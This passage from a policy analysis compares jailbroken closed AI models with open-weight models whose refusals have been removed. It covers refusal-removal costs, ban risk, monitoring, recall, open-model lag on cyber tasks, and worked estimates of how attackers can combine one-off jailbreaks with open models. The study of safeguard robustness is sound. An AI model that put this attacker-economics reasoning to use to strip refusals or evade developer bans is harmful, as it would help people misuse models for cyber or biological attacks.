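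The Forum's and Anthropic's scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither can be used to grade one that helps with a biological weapon. Adapting them would take more than a new list of tasks, because help with laboratory work is harder to measure. An assessor can test whether Kimi K2.7 finds a particular software flaw, as Anthropic did within two weeks of the order. Measuring how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which lasted eight weeks and left the answer uncertain.

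## How partial jailbreaks compare with unrestricted weights

Anthropic mainly defended Fable 5 by arguing that other models, including the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could do what the jailbreak unlocked. That defence compares a guarded frontier model with the best open model already available. The argument that a partly jailbreakable model is much safer than unrestricted weights instead compares two ways of releasing the same model.

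Comparing a closed model with its own released weights can give a different result from comparing it with existing open models. Publishing a model's weights may make it far more useful to attackers but add little to the overall risk if an equally good open model already exists. A closed model may also be much safer than its released weights would be, even though a jailbreak of it gives attackers something that no open model offers.

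### One model, four cases

The table shows four ways an attacker might have access to the same hypothetical model. Marta is in the first column and Piet in the second.

| | Closed, one-off jailbreaks | Closed, lasting universal jailbreak | Open weights, refusals intact | Open weights, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | A few per cent of attempts | Most requests | Depends on the model's own refusals | Nearly all requests |
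| Answer quality | Varies, often reduced | Nearly full with the best jailbreaks | Full, if no jailbreak is needed | Usually nearly full |
| Retries | Each failure may lead to a ban | Few needed | Unlimited and unseen | Few needed |
| Monitoring | By the developer | By the developer | None on a private machine | None on a private machine |
| Further training | Only on the developer's terms | Only on the developer's terms | By anyone with the skill | By anyone with the skill |
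| Recall after release | Developer can patch or withdraw | Developer can patch or withdraw | Impossible | Impossible |
| Cost | The developer's price, plus time for retries | The developer's price, plus finding the jailbreak | Hardware or a rented host | The same, plus removing the refusals |

Marta's 3 per cent is realistic for a well-guarded closed model. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 2.3 per cent for chemical weapons and 3.3 per cent for biological weapons.

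An open model's own refusals depend heavily on how a request looks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model with its refusals intact. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten software exploit-development tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. GLM-5.2 probably refused most of CAISI's 30 requests, but not the other tasks, because those requests stated a harmful purpose.

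Anyone with the weights and some skill can also remove the refusals. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation in which an expert red-teamer did this to the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, using about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. The model went from refusing 100 per cent of harmful test requests to refusing 5 per cent.

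The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. However, one skilled person can do it for everyone else. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an unskilled attacker may only need to find and download one.

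For the weakest closed models, finding a universal jailbreak may cost even less. FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58, although that assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The $500 figure also leaves out the expert's wages. More importantly, a developer could patch the jailbreak a week later, whereas the modified weights keep working and can be copied for free.

### How much ability survives

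Removing a model's refusals usually does little damage to its abilities. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six open models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions before and after removal. The largest change was a drop from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent, and four of the six models scored slightly higher afterwards. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 on 20 harmless chemistry tasks with its refusals and 0.81 without them.

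Removing a model's refusals can sometimes make it much less accurate. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-7B's average score on three tests fell by less than two percentage points with each of three tools for removing refusals. But one of those tools lowered the score of another small model, Yi-1.5-9B, by almost 19 points on a test of school mathematics. An attacker who picked a badly modified version could get many more wrong answers without knowing why.

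The models in these tests are smaller and older than today's best open models, and most of the questions were harmless exam questions. Much of the evidence on jailbreaks has the same limits, so the two sets of results can at least be compared. The strongest automated jailbreak in the study by Zhu and colleagues reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2 per cent. On this evidence, Piet would get answers of about the same quality from a good universal jailbreak as from open weights without refusals.

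Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and ability in one measure, which they call effective dangerous capability:

share of harmful requests answered × accuracy on related test questions

They define the *safety gap* as the increase in this number when somebody removes the safeguards. In tests on two families of open models, the gap was wider for larger models.

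Refusals hide more harmful capability in a more capable model. Suppose a large model can answer 80 per cent of the test questions correctly and a small one 40 per cent, and both answer 10 per cent of harmful requests with refusals in place and 95 per cent without them. Removing refusals raises the large model's score from 8 to 76 per cent, a gap of 68 points, and the small model's from 4 to 38 per cent, a gap of 34. A developer that tests only the guarded version could therefore miss most of the danger.

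The measure is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and the accuracy figure comes from harmless, four-option multiple-choice questions. A model with no relevant knowledge that answered every request would still score about 25 per cent.

### What the developer gives up

If Marta had the weights and her method worked on 3 per cent of attempts, she would still need about 667 attempts to get 20 answers. But she would have no account to lose, so her chance of getting all 20 would rise from 0.4 per cent to near certainty, provided that every question has some chance of being answered. In the tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

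Monitoring is not entirely lost. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that many people use open models through a cloud host, often the model's own developer. Such a host can keep logs and run classifiers. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, which counters terrorist use of the internet, is mainly concerned about users whom no host can monitor. Anyone blocked by one host can switch to another or run the model privately.

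Open weights can also make related closed models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use an open model, where nobody records their search, to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. A developer that releases one model's weights and keeps its successor closed might therefore weaken the successor's safeguards.

Further training can remove a model's refusals, and it may also make the model better at the attacker's task. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, so someone who adapts a model for legitimate work might unknowingly publish a version that is easier to misuse.

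Finally, a developer cannot take back weights it has published. Fable 5 stopped answering within five hours of the government's order. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have had almost no effect on people who had already downloaded them. A developer can publish a safer successor, but an attacker has no reason to switch unless the successor is also more capable.

Running the strongest open models still takes serious equipment. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, which are far more powerful than the hardware in a home computer. The need for such equipment only delays access for people with modest means. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

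The benefit of keeping a given model closed therefore depends on the jailbreak. Bans would almost certainly stop Marta before she had 20 answers, but they hinder Piet much less. If Piet finishes before the developer patches his jailbreak, he gets almost as much help as he would from the weights.

### How far behind the best open models are

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. The newer estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, AISI, CAISI and Lyptus Research, a company whose study The Decoder covered in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI names the closed model that GLM-5.2 matches, so its figures here are the time between the two models' release dates.

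| Date of estimate | Who measured | Kind of ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

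Open models are therefore probably about half a year behind in cyber abilities. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if that gap holds, an open model as good at these tasks would appear around March or April 2027. It could take longer if open models do not repeat the largest recent jumps.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Public tests may also overstate open models' ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that some private testers may have used hosts that run open models poorly, which would exaggerate the gap.

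The lag also varies between tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview at 92.9. On ExploitBench, where a model gets a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful exploit it can, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. CAISI had switched off the classifiers and other system-level safeguards on the closed models, so their scores are close to the most that a jailbreak could recover. Someone who already has GLM-5.2 would therefore gain a great deal from jailbreaking Mythos Preview to build exploits, but almost nothing from jailbreaking it to answer science questions.

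Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, made the same distinction in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* in the summer of 2026. In Semgrep's tests, GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding agent at finding one common type of flaw, at about 17 cents per flaw found. But Dennison said no open model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

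Results from July support him. Kimi K3, a newer open model, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench but did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development. Its lack of ability therefore limited misuse more than its refusals did.

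Dennison's claim may already be out of date. In October, Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, had built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the model did not have to discover the flaws. Even so, an attacker could cause this serious harm without jailbreaking any frontier model.

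In tests by the company Vals in November 2026, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of tasks on simulated company networks. OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 per cent. The models followed multi-step instructions, which probably made the tests easier than an intrusion they had to plan themselves. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

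A low price per run helps an attacker only if the model can eventually succeed, because repeated runs won't get it past a step it can't do. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its ranges cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. But on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model released seven months earlier.

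### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. The models they studied are long out of date, but few developers have tested their own open weights so aggressively.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still performed well on general benchmarks. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with a web browser and another to solve computer-security exercises.

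The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with a copy of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. The tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on one internal biology test and lower on the rest, but the two did about equally well on outside tests by SecureBio. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding a browser. Training helped very little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as poor time management.

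OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that even the tuned model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75 per cent of them. They considered this feasible for an attacker searching open-source code in private, but likely to deter one trying to avoid detection on a live system.

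By using o3 without refusals as the baseline, the researchers compared gpt-oss with the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. An attacker with only one-off jailbreaks would get much less from o3, so the release of gpt-oss could have increased what that attacker could do by more than the comparison shows. The comparison with other open models does not have this problem, but the researchers probably underestimated those models because they did not give them the same extra training.

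The reassuring result does not apply to current open models. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 scores well above o3 on Epoch AI's index. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Adding a partial jailbreak to an open model

An attacker can use both an open model and a jailbroken closed one. As an illustration, suppose a project has 20 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. Suppose also that an open model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and a frontier model without safeguards 99 per cent.

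- With the open model alone, the project succeeds 0.97^20, or 54 per cent of the time.
- With the unguarded frontier model alone, it succeeds 0.99^20, or 82 per cent of the time.
- If a partial jailbreak makes the frontier model usable for 12 of the steps and the open model does the other eight, it succeeds 0.99^12 × 0.97^8, or 69 per cent of the time.

So a partial jailbreak can add to what open weights provide, even if it could never complete the project alone. But this assumes that the jailbreak does not make the answers worse. The frontier model's advantage is only two percentage points per step, so a small jailbreak tax is enough to remove it.

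| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Frontier model for 12 steps, open model for 8 | Frontier model for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 82% |
| 1% | 62% | 67% |
| 2% | 55% | 55% |
| 7.7%, the average for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort | 27% | 16% |

A jailbreak with a 2 per cent loss gives the attacker no real advantage over using the open model throughout. At the average loss for Opus 4.6, the attacker is much less likely to succeed than with the open model alone, which would have succeeded 54 per cent of the time.

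The result changes if the open model's weakness is concentrated in a few steps, as the ExploitBench scores suggest it sometimes is. Suppose it still gets 18 of the 20 steps right 97 per cent of the time, but the two hardest only 20 per cent of the time. Alone, it finishes about 2 per cent of projects. Using the frontier model for those two steps raises that to 57 per cent, or 48 per cent if the jailbreak reduces the frontier model's accuracy by 7.7 per cent.

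Marta could manage this with one-off jailbreaks. With a 1 per cent chance of a ban after each failure, she has a 57 per cent chance of getting two particular answers before she loses her account. If she uses the open model for any answer she misses, she finishes about 35 per cent of her projects, compared with 2 per cent without the jailbreaks. She also has to know which two steps need the better model, and a novice may not.

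As open models improve, an attacker needs a guarded model for fewer steps, and a few one-off jailbreaks may be enough for those. This weakens the argument that serious misuse needs many answers from a guarded model. But if open models become nearly as good at the hard steps too, the jailbreaks will add little.

### Whether closed models keep their advantage

Some in the policy debate argue that cheap universal jailbreaks erase most of the advantage of keeping a model closed. The best evidence for this is FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its point that attackers can turn to whichever available model has the weakest safeguards. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, similarly says that because of progress in open models, restricting access to the strongest closed models may work less well than their developers had hoped.

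*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a class of attack for which defences already exist, and that other developers already use those defences. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on them, which governments could require of the AI systems they buy. If such defences are available, the low cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 is a reason to improve its safeguards rather than to give up on safeguards in general. FAR.AI does not conclude that closed models might as well be open.

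The opposing position is that hosted models keep their advantage because developers retain control over them. Hadley emphasises that the developer of a hosted model can see who uses it and for what, and can update or withdraw it. AISI similarly warns that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because safeguards matter as much as ability. In his view, an open model can be more dangerous than a slightly more capable closed one.

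A critic can object that these measures help only when developers use them, and SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak. The measures can also come too late to stop a quick attack. In such cases, the practical difference between closed and open-weight models may be small for months at a time.

But a company can still make a poorly guarded closed model safer later. If somebody used Grok 4.5 to cause a disaster, SpaceXAI could withdraw it the same day, and a government could order the company to do so, but nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2. The first position is therefore strongest for quick attacks on poorly guarded models, and the second for long projects and for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

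Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, defends open models on different grounds. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to The Next Web, he argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving the example of a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week when a hospital cannot. AISI also lists benefits of open models unrelated to security, such as keeping data private and having a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

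Much of this debate uses the idea of *marginal risk*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that people should judge an open model by how much it adds to the risk from closed models and existing technologies, such as search engines. They said assessments should also consider existing defences and how easily society could defend against the added risk. They reviewed research on misuse, including cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

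In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than it had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about open weights after releasing them. AISI and CAISI have since tested open and closed models on the same cyber tasks.

Wallace and colleagues also identified a weakness in relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable, while the series makes dangerous abilities available to everyone. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Easy jailbreaks create a similar problem. A new open model may appear to add almost nothing to what attackers can already get from a jailbroken Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI could fix the jailbreak next month, leaving the open model as the only easy source of that help.

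The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk before release but apparently does not yet cover open ones. If a developer waited six months before publishing a model's weights, honest users would lose six months of the benefits, but defenders would have time to fix flaws that the model can find. The developer could also still cancel the release if testers discovered something worse.
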